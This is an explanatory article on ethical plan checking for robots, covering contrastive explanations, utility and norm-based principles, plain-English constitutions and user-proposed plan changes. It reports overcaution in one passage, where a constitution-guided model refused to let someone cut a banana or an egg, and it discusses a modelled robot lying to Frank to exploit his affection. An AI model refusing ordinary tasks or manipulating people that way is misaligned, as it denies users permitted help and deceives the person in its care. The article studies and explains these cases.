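# Proposing changes to an ethical robot's plan and being told why they are accepted or rejected

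## What it means to propose a change to an ethical robot's plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops *planners*, programs that work out courses of action in advance. A planner takes in a *planning model*, a formal description of a small world that covers the facts that can hold there, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner then produces a *plan*, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Robotics researchers use planners for jobs as different as tidying a children's room and inspecting underwater equipment.

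A few research systems also test the finished plan against explicit ethical rules. They let a person propose a different plan, test that plan too, and tell the person why it passed or failed.

### Frank and the moderator

In the film *Robot & Frank*, an ageing former jewel thief gets a domestic robot to look after him. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, took the pair and gave them a dilemma. The robot has to keep Frank healthy, which means getting him to exercise, and Frank has grown fond of it. It can beg him to exercise. Or it can lie, and tell him that it will be decommissioned if it cannot keep him healthy, which would exploit his affection. A human moderator looks over the robot's plans, finds the lie, and wants to know why the robot did not beg instead. (One sentence of the paper has begging as the original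 plan. The worked explanation has the lie, and that is the order that fits the moderator's worry.)

In a planner, lying and begging are labels with preconditions and effects. The paper assumes that actions happen one at a time, take no time and always have their stated effects, so begging works on Frank in this example whenever the robot tries it. If only the goal mattered, the robot could use either action.

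The robot is "ethical" only in the sense that it applies rules and valuations that people wrote. People give each action and each fact a moral value: Frank's health is good, his ill health is bad, begging is neutral, and lying is bad in itself. They also write an *ethical principle*, a formal test that a whole plan passes or fails. Krarup and colleagues test whole plans because a single decision may make no sense outside its context. One such principle is that no action in the plan may be bad in itself, so a plan that includes the lie fails. If the person who built the model had forgotten to mark lying as bad, that plan would pass.

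That is one reason to let users challenge a plan. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, note that ethical behaviour is notoriously hard to define formally. They conclude that judging a plan is not enough, and that users who suspect the system could behave better should be able to suggest how. In their version of the story, Frank himself questions the plan. Jennifer, whom he loves, works somewhere that is about to close, and he and the robot plan a heist to win her affection. Under Frank's own principle, only the good that comes of a plan counts, and impressing Jennifer scores highest, so the check correctly finds the heist permissible. Frank still has doubts, and asks why they are performing a heist rather than buying her flowers.

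### Why people ask "rather than"

The moderator and Frank both ask questions of the form "why A rather than B?" Such a question is *contrastive*, and B is its *contrast case* (much of the literature says "foil"). In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton uses contrast to explain why two people can want different explanations of the same event. If there is a famine in India, the drought may explain why it came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both contributed to the famine, but each explains only one of these contrasts.

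Lipton proposes that a good answer cites something that made the difference, usually a cause on one side with no counterpart on the other. If a scholar went to Monash rather than Oxford, an invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford didn't invite him. Likewise, having good friends at Monash doesn't explain the choice if he also has good friends at Oxford.

The same filter applies to robots. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it would explain either action equally well. "Because Frank needs exercise" is a poor answer to the moderator for the same reason. It is true, but it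 is equally a reason to beg. The two plans differ because the model marks lying as bad but not begging, and the explanation that Krarup and colleagues' system generates states only this difference.

The answer explains little, since lying counts as bad only because somebody entered it as bad. Still, the moderator has learned that begging also reaches the goal, at least in the model, and that the first plan failed because of the entry for lying.

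According to the research that Miller reviews, people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and they do so to understand the other party well enough to predict what it will do. A surprise already involves a contrast between what happened and what the person expected. Miller also argues, following an earlier paper by Lipton, that contrastive questions ("why A rather than B?") are easier to answer. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention the six legs, while a full account of what makes something a beetle would also have to cover eyes, wings and other features. A person who names a contrast case also shows which part of the system puzzles them. But people often just ask "why A?", and somebody then has to guess what B is.

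Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans: a family crossing a river, packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and the researchers classed 151 of them, about 90%, as contrastive questions about the plan. For two of the videos, participants had been told to ask only about decisions in the plan, which might have biased the count. But they could ask anything about the first video, and 65 of their 67 questions about it still began with "why".

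The 90% figure depends on a generous reading of the questions, though. In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan at all, and the researchers supplied the action's absence as the contrast case. Only 35 questions named or implied a particular action that should have been there instead, as the moderator does with begging. Philosophers disagree about whether a bare "why A?" always implies a contrast; Miller cites two, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some such questions only express curiosity about how something came about. The three plans also had little or no moral content, so the study could not show how people question a plan that seems wrong to them rather than odd.

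### From Mars rovers to moral verdicts

Researchers had the idea of letting people argue with a planner before they applied it to ethics. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith (2012) drew on his experience at NASA. During the first year of the Mars Exploration Rover mission, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. They wanted it to do more than its time, energy and data storage allowed. Planning software usually came in only after the scientists had set their goals. Smith objected that the scientists did not know at the outset what was achievable, or even what they preferred, and found out by proposing options and examining them.

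So he wanted scientists to use the planner earlier. They would keep the parts of a draft plan they liked, add demands (do this before 4pm, do that one first), and ask what would happen if an activity were delayed or why the plan didn't satisfy a preference. He suggested answering the "why" questions by running the planner again with the preference enforced and comparing the two plans, which is essentially what later systems do.

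Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, turned the idea into a research programme by listing six questions that users should be able to ask a planner. One is why the planner did not do something else "(that I would have done)". Their method is to follow the plan up to the point where the user disagrees, insert the user's action, and replan from there. They thought planning was well suited to this because, following a maxim of the field, its models contain "axioms, not advice", meaning they describe what is possible in the world, not how to choose. Users can therefore dispute what is possible without knowing how the planner searches.

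For Fox and colleagues, a satisfactory answer shows that the person's alternative would lead to no valid plan, or to one no better than the planner's. *Explainable planning* became a field with its own surveys, and one of them, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), similarly requires an explanation to let the person verify that the planner could not have produced the alternative, or that the alternative is equivalent or worse. In both accounts, explanations serve to justify the planner's plan, and the person keeps asking questions until they are satisfied.

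Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), who built a working version of the approach, pointed out in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* that a user's suggestion might improve the plan, because planners that handle time and quantities cannot be expected to find the best one. Under the method Krarup and colleagues described in 2021, if the suggestion leads to a better plan, the system should acknowledge that and explain why.

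The 2020 proposal applied all this to ethics. Krarup and colleagues compared plans by whether they pass an ethical principle, whereas earlier systems had compared them by cost, duration or preference. In their one worked example, the planner's own plan is impermissible and the moderator's is permissible. They designed the system as a wrapper around an existing planner, so that users could keep a planner and a model they already trusted. The fuller 2022 system offers three principles to choose from, makes the planner look for plans that satisfy them, and comes with an online study of whether the explanations help people.

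The person first suggests a change, usually by asking a question such as "Why lie, rather than beg?" A program turns the suggestion into a constraint (the plan must include begging and must not include lying) and adds it to the planning model. The same planner then solves the altered model to produce the *hypothetical plan*, which follows the suggestion. Both plans then go through the ethical check, under a principle that the person has picked. The program works out which facts determine the verdict on each plan and puts the two reasons side by side in a *contrastive explanation*, an explanation of why A was chosen or rejected in comparison with B. The person can stop there, suggest a change to the hypothetical plan, or ask the same question under another principle.

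### What the person wants to change, and why

The suggestion "beg instead of lying" changes the plan's actions, and the ethical systems can take suggestions of this kind. In 2022, Krarup and colleagues limited the questions to those about which actions a plan includes, which it leaves out, and the order of its actions.

The change a user proposes may not capture their real objection. Borgo and colleagues describe a user who has two packages to deliver and two trucks, and would like to hold one truck in reserve. The user asks for the first package to go into the truck that carries the second. The planner does this but moves the second package to the other truck, so the plan still uses both. Replanning from the moment of the objection, with the second package already aboard, did produce a plan with a single delivery truck. But the user could only express the goal of keeping a truck free as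 an action, so the goal itself never entered the model.

Frank's moderator could also have a goal, such as having the robot leave the old man in peace for a day. Smith's scientists revised their goals constantly; the purpose of the exercise was to find out what they wanted.

The moderator may instead object to the rules. Somebody might hold that begging a lonely man who is fond of you is itself manipulation, and that "neutral" is the wrong value for it. Somebody else might think a lie is acceptable if it keeps him alive. Meeting either objection would mean editing the valuations or the principle, not just swapping one action for another. The 2022 system offers a more limited option, which is to switch between principles that somebody else wrote. Its worked example is the trolley problem, in which a conductor can let a train kill five people or pull a lever so that it kills one. Under a do-no-harm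 principle, pulling the lever is impermissible because it would cause a death. The conductor asks again under a utilitarian principle, which compares outcomes. Pulling the lever is now permissible, and he decides to do it.

The purpose of a suggestion determines what counts as success. A moderator who proposes begging may only want to understand how the robot treats lies, in which case the exchange can succeed without changing the plan. If the moderator wants a better plan, the exchange succeeds only if the robot ends up begging. If the moderator wants to correct the rules, the most useful result is a plainly wrong verdict, like the one that permits Frank's heist.

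The planning literature mostly addresses the first two purposes. In 2021 Krarup and colleagues described the aim as to understand the constraints behind a plan and, ultimately, to arrive at a satisfactory one. They allow that a user may instead conclude that the planner's model is deficient and leave with their own plan, but their planner does not learn from this, so any repair to the model has to happen outside the dialogue. Such repair can be the main concern when a planner is new. Krarup and colleagues also report that when engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users at first asked mainly about the model, to make sure it was correct. They asked about particular actions later, once they had come to trust the model.

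Miller notes that the two sides of an explanation can want different things. The user wants to understand a decision, while the system's explanation may serve to win the user's confidence, and a less accurate explanation might do that better. It therefore matters how these dialogues affect trust. In 2020, Krarup and colleagues said they would run user studies to evaluate whether the process changes people's trust in the system to produce ethical plans. The study they published in 2022 tested whether people who had read the robot's explanation of one verdict could predict its verdict on a new dilemma, but it did not measure trust.

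People can predict a robot's decisions without trusting it. Someone who learns that Frank's robot judges by outcomes alone can predict that it will approve a lie that keeps Frank healthy, and may reasonably trust it less for that. Ideally, the exchange should produce *calibrated trust*, meaning that people rely on the robot where it is right and not where it is wrong. A test of calibrated trust has to record when people rely on the robot as well as what they expect it to say.

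## Writing down the ethical rules

Before a program can check a plan for Frank's robot, someone has to turn thoughts like "lying is bad" and "his health matters" into something the program can compute. Researchers have used numbers, logical formulas and, more recently, rules in plain English that a language model applies.

### Putting numbers on actions and facts

The 2022 system of Krarup and colleagues stores the moral values of actions and facts as numbers in a *utility function*, written *u*. A negative number means bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. A fact and its opposite have separate values, so "Frank is healthy" can be worth 5 without "Frank is not healthy" being worth −5. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it, and doesn't include the values of actions.

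The scheme goes back to *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, in which Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how to apply ethical principles to whole plans. They point out that a robot that had to justify every step by its immediate results could never make things slightly worse now to make them much better later.

By design, the numbers don't have to be consistent. A modeller can call an action neutral even if everything it brings about is bad, because in some ethical theories an act is right or wrong in itself. The drawback is that the program can't distinguish a considered moral view from an oversight.

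The sum also covers only the final state. If the robot upsets Frank on Monday and comforts him on Tuesday, the total does not include Monday's distress. To count it, the modeller has to add a fact such as "Frank has been distressed", which becomes true when the harm happens and stays true afterwards. Lindner and colleagues suggest this device but leave its use to the modeller.

### Three tests for a plan

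The three ethical principles in the 2022 system use these numbers in different ways.

Under *deontology*, a plan is permissible if it contains no action that is bad in itself, meaning that *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 for every action *a* in the plan. The actions' consequences do not affect whether the plan is permissible.

*Utilitarianism* permits a plan only if its final state is among the best that the robot could have reached: *u*(final state) ≥ *u*(*s*) for every reachable state *s*. Reachable states are all those that some sequence of actions could produce, including states in which the robot hasn't achieved its goal. A plan can therefore do what the user wanted and a lot of good, but still be impermissible because something better was possible.

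The *do-no-harm* principle permits a plan if it causes none of the bad facts that hold at the end. A plan causes a fact if the fact holds in the final state and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Harm that was there from the start and that the robot leaves alone doesn't count, so a robot that does nothing always satisfies the principle.

Anyone programming these tests from the paper must first correct a misprint. The formal definition makes something bad if 0 < *u*(*p*), which is also the paper's condition for being good. Taken literally, this would make the do-no-harm principle forbid the robot to make Frank healthy. The paper's prose defines bad as below zero, and its examples only work that way, so the formula should read *u*(*p*) < 0. The same misprint appears in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney. Felix Lindner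 co-wrote both papers, so the error was probably copied with the rest of the definition.

In 2019, Lindner and colleagues defined causing harm differently, saying that a plan causes a bad fact if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have avoided it. The program has to consider every combination of actions, because harm can have more than one sufficient cause. If a robot leaves a pan of oil on the stove and also drops a lit match on the carpet, there would still be a fire if it left out only one of those actions.

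The two definitions usually agree, but they differ if, for example, the kitchen floor is already muddy when the robot drives across it with muddy wheels. One of the robot's actions had "the floor is muddy" as an effect, so by the 2022 test the robot caused the mud. By the 2019 test it didn't, because the floor would have been muddy anyway.

### Frank's case in numbers

Krarup and colleagues gave no numbers for Frank in their 2020 paper, so this is a constructed example. Frank starts out neither healthy nor distressed. Being healthy is worth +5 and being distressed is worth −2. Begging is neutral and makes him healthy. Lying is worth −1 in itself. It also makes him healthy, but leaves him distressed because he now fears losing the robot. Everything else is worth zero.

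Begging leads to a state worth 5, and lying leads to one worth 5 − 2 = 3. No other sequence of actions leads to a state worth more than 5.

| Principle | Begging | Lying | Lying, if the model has no fact "distressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible: lying is a bad action | impermissible: lying is a bad action |
| Utilitarianism | permissible: 5 is the best reachable value | impermissible: 3 is less than 5 | permissible: 5 equals the best |
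| Do-no-harm | permissible | impermissible: the plan caused his distress | permissible: no bad fact holds at the end |

With the full model, lying fails under all three principles. The last column shows the verdicts when the modeller overlooks Frank's distress. Utilitarianism and do-no-harm now permit the lie, and only deontology still rules it out, even though the lie would upset Frank just as much. The verdict depends on what the modeller recorded, and a moderator who tries one principle after another gets no indication that a fact is missing.

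Distress could be worth −0.01 or −200 and the table would stay the same. Deontology and do-no-harm depend only on whether a number is below zero. Under utilitarianism, the sizes matter when each plan has its own bad effect. If begging annoyed Frank, and the modeller put annoyance at −3, the total would be 2 for begging and 3 for lying. Lying would then be the only permissible way to get him to exercise under utilitarianism, and do-no-harm would reject both plans.

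Lindner and Möllney found the same dependence in the trolley problem. Their program permits pulling the lever under deontology because they gave that action a value of zero. With a negative value, the program forbids it, which matches how many textbooks apply deontology. They conclude that a moral judgement depends on both the principle and how someone models the situation.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

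In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track. He dies and five others live. Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man, although the numbers of dead are the same. The *principle of double effect* draws a line between the two cases. In the 2019 formalisation by Lindner and colleagues, a plan has to meet five conditions:

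1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one of the goals is good.
3. None of the goals is bad.
4. No bad fact is a means to a goal.
5. The final state has a total value above zero.

The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". The program deletes the bad fact from the effects of the plan's actions, trying every combination of those effects, and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. If it deletes the one man's death from the effects of pulling the lever, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect. The big man's death on the track is a means, because nothing stops the trolley once the program deletes that death from the effects of pushing him.

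Pulling the lever and pushing both end in a state worth +4 (five survivors at +5 and one death at −1), while doing nothing ends at −4, so utilitarianism permits both plans. Under double effect, pulling the lever meets all five conditions, but pushing fails two of them because the act itself also has a negative value in the model.

For Frank, the first condition rules out the lie whether or not the model includes his distress. If the modeller regards lying as neutral, the lie passes even with his distress included, because the final state is worth 3 and Frank is still healthy if the program deletes the distress. But in the story he exercises *because* he is afraid of losing the robot, which sounds very much like using his distress as a means. The model doesn't capture this because it treats "lie" as one action that produces both health and distress directly. If the modeller split it into two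 steps, so that the lie causes distress and only the distress gets Frank to exercise, the lie would fail the fourth condition.

Lindner and colleagues also formalised a stricter principle based on Asimov's first law, under which a robot must neither cause harm nor let it happen if any plan could prevent it. No plan is permissible in either trolley case, because each death could be prevented, but only by a plan that leads to another death.

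The 2020 prototype could explain verdicts under all the principles in the 2019 paper. The 2022 system has only the three in the table, and Krarup and colleagues say their explanations still need to be tested on more complicated principles, such as double effect.

### The cost of checking

The principles differ greatly in how much computation they require. For deontology, the program goes through the plan once and looks up the value of each action. For utilitarianism, it has to establish that no sequence of actions leads to a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Deciding whether a plan exists at all is also PSPACE-complete, so checking a plan against utilitarianism can take as much computation as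 finding one.

Their versions of do-no-harm and double effect are *co-NP-complete*. Given the right set of actions to leave out, the program can quickly confirm that the plan caused harm. To be sure that there is no such set, it may have to try every possible set, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million. The 2022 version of do-no-harm avoids this search, since the program only has to run the plan and note which action had which effect. This makes the check much faster but also leads to the odd verdict on the muddy floor. All these results describe worst cases, and any of the checks is trivial for a model as small as Frank's.

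According to Stenseke and Balkenius in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, the longer 2020 journal version of the work also has deontology needing little computation and utilitarianism needing a lot. They also cite a 2005 analysis that found both approaches need exponential time in the worst case, and they take the conflict as a sign that researchers still understand the subject poorly.

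One argument for rules about actions is speed, but Stenseke and Balkenius object that somebody must already know which rules are right and how to apply them in every situation. Weighing consequences does not require such rules, but outside the laboratory it can be hard to work out which actions are possible and what they would lead to.

They tried a combination in a simulation with ten situations, in which each action had a consequence worth between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and then chose the best. Another did the same, but stored the best action it found for each situation as a rule ("in situation X, do Y"). The second program reached the same values with a twentieth of the computation. But the simulation supplied the moral value of every outcome, which Frank's modeller has to get right.

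### Ranking the rules

A permissible-or-not test is of little help when the robot can't satisfy every rule at once. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, approached this with *norms*, single rules that the robot should obey, and had the robot break them as little as possible. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It could walk out with the other without paying. It has two norms:

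```
⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))
```

This is a form of *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always", F means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The letter *o* stands for any item in the shop. The first norm forbids leaving the shop with anything unpaid for, and the second requires the robot to leave with everything. The angle brackets mean that the program counts the items for which a norm fails. This count is the norm's *violation cost*.

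If the robot buys the glasses and leaves, it obeys the norm against theft but violates the norm of bringing everything home once, because the watch is missing. If it buys the glasses and steals the watch, it violates only the norm against theft, once. The designer gives each norm a priority and a weight so that the robot can choose between these plans. Among norms with the same priority, the robot minimises the weighted sum of violations, so it may violate one norm to satisfy another. But no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a higher-priority one. Kasenberg and colleagues give the norm against theft the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and goes home without the watch. If the two norms had the same priority, it would steal the watch if bringing everything home had a greater weight than avoiding theft.

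Temporal logic suits rules like this one because they forbid a combination of things that are each acceptable alone, such as leaving a shop and holding a watch. With a utility function, the modeller would have to invent a fact such as "the robot has stolen the watch" and attach it to the right actions. With norms, the robot can also still choose a plan when every option breaks a norm, and it can use a list of the norms it broke to answer a user's questions about its rules.

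The ranking itself can be too blunt. Suppose "never lie to Frank" ranks above "keep Frank healthy". If begging no longer gets Frank to exercise, the robot will let his health decline, however ill he gets, rather than tell one lie. If the order is reversed, it will lie whenever that is the only way to get him to exercise. A designer who finds both outcomes unacceptable can put the two norms on one level, but must then decide how many lies are acceptable to protect Frank's health, which again means choosing numbers.

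The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly what its actions will do. Its norms have to be fairly simple for it to state them in readable English. The translation can handle a rule that Bob must not injure anyone, but not a rule that nobody may injure anyone. Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in their notation has a coherent English version.

### Constitutions in plain English

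In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English, and nobody knew how to program that. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have changed this. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a model a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, and ask whether an instruction would violate it. The model answers true or false, and can also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a fix. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model cites a rule about fire hazards and proposes turning the stove off first.

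The Google DeepMind team also used models to write the rules. The team gave a model photographs of ordinary homes and offices, and it proposed something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, which an image generator then added. The first model then described situations that might arise, along with good and bad instructions and rules to prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program merged the rules and left out those that repeated or contradicted earlier ones.

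In a further step called *auto-amending*, a language model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

The improvement on ordinary questions was modest. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, agreed with people's judgements 83.6% of the time without a constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's three laws and 87.7% with the highest-ranked generated constitution. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a constitution, because without one the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage.

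A second test measured how much the model's judgements depended on the written rules. The researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution. Agreement fell to 33.6% without a constitution and 65.1% with Asimov's laws, but only to 80.9% with the top-ranked constitution. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of that constitution's two scores. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do had the best ordinary score in the main comparison, 88.8%, but fell to 61.3% in this test. A text that short leaves nearly all the moral judgement to the model, whereas a specific rule like "do not exit the fenced area" leaves very little.

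The same rules can also produce different verdicts with different models. On questions drawn from hospital injury reports, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised agreement for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6% to 92.0%. Amending the rules did not always help either. On ordinary questions, ten rounds of amendments lowered the score for Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%.

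When the researchers tried the system live on video calls, it refused to let someone cut a banana on the grounds that it was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, citing a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the first response as a failure of common sense, but not the second, because people disagree about using animals for food.

When the rules are in plain language, somebody in the moderator's position can read them and object to them without learning any logic. Plain-language rules also cover situations that no modeller has described. One of the generated constitutions forbids actions that are "harmful, manipulative, or disrespectful to others", which would presumably rule out the lie to Frank even if nobody had entered his distress as a fact. Whether it would also rule out begging a lonely man who is fond of the robot depends on how the model interprets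 "manipulative", whereas a utility function records that decision as a number anybody can look up. The tests dealt with single instructions, so they don't show how well a model would judge a whole plan in which every step looks harmless.

### Who sets the values

In the 2022 system, whoever builds the planning model chooses the numbers and decides which facts to include. Two of the three verdicts about Frank's lie depended on which facts were included. Users of the shopping robot can ask what its norms are, but the designer has already fixed the priorities and weights.

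Sermanet and colleagues want people to have the final say over a constitution and to adapt it to where the robot works. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a human is near, while a hospital needs robots that can work next to people. To make these changes, people have to read the rules, but the top-ranked constitution is about 298,000 characters long, which Sermanet and colleagues concede is very long for people to read and analyse. A shorter constitution, with 32 rules and 12,545 characters, averaged 82.3% over the two tests, two points below the top-ranked one, and hospital staff could read it in about ten minutes.

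## Taking the user's suggestion

Frank's moderator wants the robot to beg instead of lying. A planner can use this suggestion only after it has been converted into facts, actions or goals, and each way of converting it limits what the moderator can ask for.

### Picking a question from a menu

In the system Krarup and colleagues published in 2021, users choose a question form, such as "Why is this action not in the plan?", from a menu. They then select the action from a list taken from the planning model. The program uses a fixed procedure for each form to turn the question into a constraint.

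"Why lie, rather than beg?" needs two of these recipes, one that includes an action and one that excludes an action. Applied to Frank's robot, and written in words instead of the planner's own notation, they would change the model like this:

```
Action "beg"      effects:  Frank is healthy
                          + "has begged" becomes true

Action "lie"      effects:  Frank is healthy, Frank is distressed
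                          + "has not lied" becomes false

Starting state              Frank is not healthy
                          + "has not lied" is true

Goal                        Frank is healthy
                          + "has begged" is true
                          + "has not lied" is true
```

The lines with a plus sign are new. To include begging, the program creates a fact, "has begged", which only begging can make true, and adds it to the goal. Only a plan in which the robot begs can then reach the goal. To exclude lying, the program creates a fact that is true at the start and adds it to the goal. Lying makes this fact false and no action makes it true again, so any plan that contains the lie fails. After the planner solves the altered model, the program checks the plan against the original model to make sure the robot could carry it out.

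Krarup and colleagues worked through their seven question forms using the example of a small warehouse. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. A robot must set up a shelf before either of them can unload a pallet there, and they can't be in the same place at once. In the planner's own 20-minute plan, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets.

| The user asks | The constraint | The new plan |
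|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2 at shelf 6? | Tom must do so at some point | 23.5 minutes; Tom delivers pallet 2 |
| Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | Tom must never do so | 23.5 minutes; Tom would block Jerry's way, so Tom delivers pallet 2 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load pallet 2 there? | Keep the plan up to that point, have Tom load the pallet, then replan | None exists |
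| Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2? | Jerry must unload pallet 2 first | 27.5 minutes; Tom delivers pallet 1 |
| Why does Jerry unload pallet 2 outside minutes 11 to 13? | Jerry may do so only in those minutes | 23.5 minutes; Tom delivers pallet 2 |
| Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | Jerry must do so in those minutes | None exists; Jerry can't get there in time |
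| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8, not at least 8 minutes later? | Tom must wait until then | 27.5 minutes; Jerry has to wait for Tom |

In both the first and third questions, the user wants Tom to load pallet 2 at shelf 6. If the user asks the planner to include that action somewhere in the plan, the plan takes three and a half minutes longer. If the user asks for it in place of what Tom was about to do, the robots can't finish the job, because both are then holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying something. Both answers are correct, but a user who asked for the replacement could easily conclude that Tom can never take that pallet.

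The planner can also satisfy a suggestion without doing what the user wanted. The user who asked about the order of Jerry's deliveries wanted to see Jerry make them in the reverse order. The planner satisfied the constraint by giving one delivery to Tom. To see Jerry make both, the user has to ask again and include the delivery that went to Tom.

In another case, the user asks that Tom set up shelf 4, which nobody needs. Tom makes a detour to set it up, and the rest of the plan stays the same. Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter method that requires the action to contribute to a goal. Tom then took pallet 1 to shelf 4, put it down and picked it up again before continuing, which lengthened the plan to 29 minutes. Setting up the shelf now contributed to the delivery, because Tom couldn't have put the pallet down there otherwise.

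The moderator could run into the same problem. If they only ask for the plan to include begging, the planner could still have the robot both beg and lie.

A menu can't cover everything people want to ask, either. There is no form for "Why did pallet 1 take so long?", because the model has no way to refer to the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues point out that users can get closer by asking a series of questions, each adding a constraint to the last, and that enough questions could specify any valid plan. But the questions can only use the model's vocabulary, so users can't ask about Frank's distress if the modeller left it out.

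Constraints can also make a problem harder to solve. When Krarup and colleagues put 840 randomly generated questions to a planner, across 12 standard problems, the median delay was under four seconds. But in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. It hadn't proved any of these impossible. The interface only displays a message that it obtained no plan, so a moderator who asks for a plan without the lie might conclude that the robot has to lie, when the planner only needed more time. The message should at least show whether the planner ran out of time or proved that no plan exists.

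### Sketching part of a plan

The moderator may want to suggest more than a single swap. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) lets users propose a *partial plan*, a few actions in a certain order, and leave the planner to fill in the rest. Users build it by adding, deleting and moving actions in a list, with the system's own plan alongside for reference.

In the example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire. The chief wants to send out the small fire engines, send out the big ones, post on social media and address the press, in that order. This can't work in the planner's model, because the two kinds of engine can't go out together and the press will already have the news once the post is up. The chief doesn't know either fact. RADAR-X reports one of them, which is enough to show that the suggestion can't work as a whole.

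But the suggestion still shows what the chief would like, so the system can look for the nearest workable plan. It gives the planner two versions of each action on the chief's list. One is the real action, and the other only ticks that action off, at a much higher cost. The planner has to tick off everything on the list at the lowest total cost, so it drops as few of the chief's actions as it can.

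In this case the planner kept the small engines and the press statement and dropped the other two. It could have kept just as many by choosing the big engines and the social media post, which the chief may well have preferred. RADAR-X therefore offers two alternatives. It can show the chief each clash and ask which action to give up, or it can list the largest workable combinations and let the chief pick one. Each took about 30 seconds in this example. Suggestions with more actions could take far longer, because the program searches through subsets of them.

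With an ethical robot, I would expect the automatic choice to cause more trouble.

 

Suppose the moderator suggests that the robot admit an earlier lie, then beg, then leave Frank alone for the rest of the day. If the robot can't do all three, the nearest workable plan might leave out the admission. The method doesn't record which action was the moral point of the suggestion and which was a courtesy, so the moderator has to decide.

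Editing a list makes misunderstandings unlikely, but users have to work with names such as "DEPLOY BIG ENGINES FIRECHIEF MESAFIRE BYENG". They can also speak their suggestion, as long as they use complete action names. The system then displays a transcript and waits for them to confirm it, in case of speech recognition errors.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people would ask the system to compare its plan with their own. They had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery task and then showed them a different one, which looked invalid from what the students knew about the task. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't suggested their plan, and the other 20 asked why it had suggested its plan rather than any other. Most therefore didn't bring up their own plan, even though they had just chosen it and only had to select the question. The students worked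 with complete plans, and the study did not test the search for the nearest workable plan.

### Telling the robot to follow a different rule

The moderator may want the robot to stop lying altogether, not just today. The shopping robot from the last section, which can afford only one of the two items its user wants, accepts this kind of change in ordinary English. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) gave the robot a parser to analyse the grammar of a sentence and a further step to translate the result into temporal logic.

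The phrase a user chooses determines whether the robot adds or removes a norm. "You must" adds a requirement and "you mustn't" adds a prohibition. "You don't have to" removes a requirement, and "you may" removes a prohibition. The paper lists "can't" among the phrases that add a prohibition, but "can not" among those that remove a requirement. "You can't leave the store" therefore forbids the robot to leave, while "you can not leave the store" means it is free to stay. People who say these sentences aloud, or type them in a hurry, may not notice the difference.

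Users can also try out a change before they make it. In one of the paper's dialogues, the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot keeps its real rules and works out what it would have done without the one the user named. It mentions only the rule against leaving with unpaid goods when the user asks which rules it would follow. When the user asks what it would have done, it says it would have left the store without breaking any rules. The user says, "Make it so", and the robot agrees.

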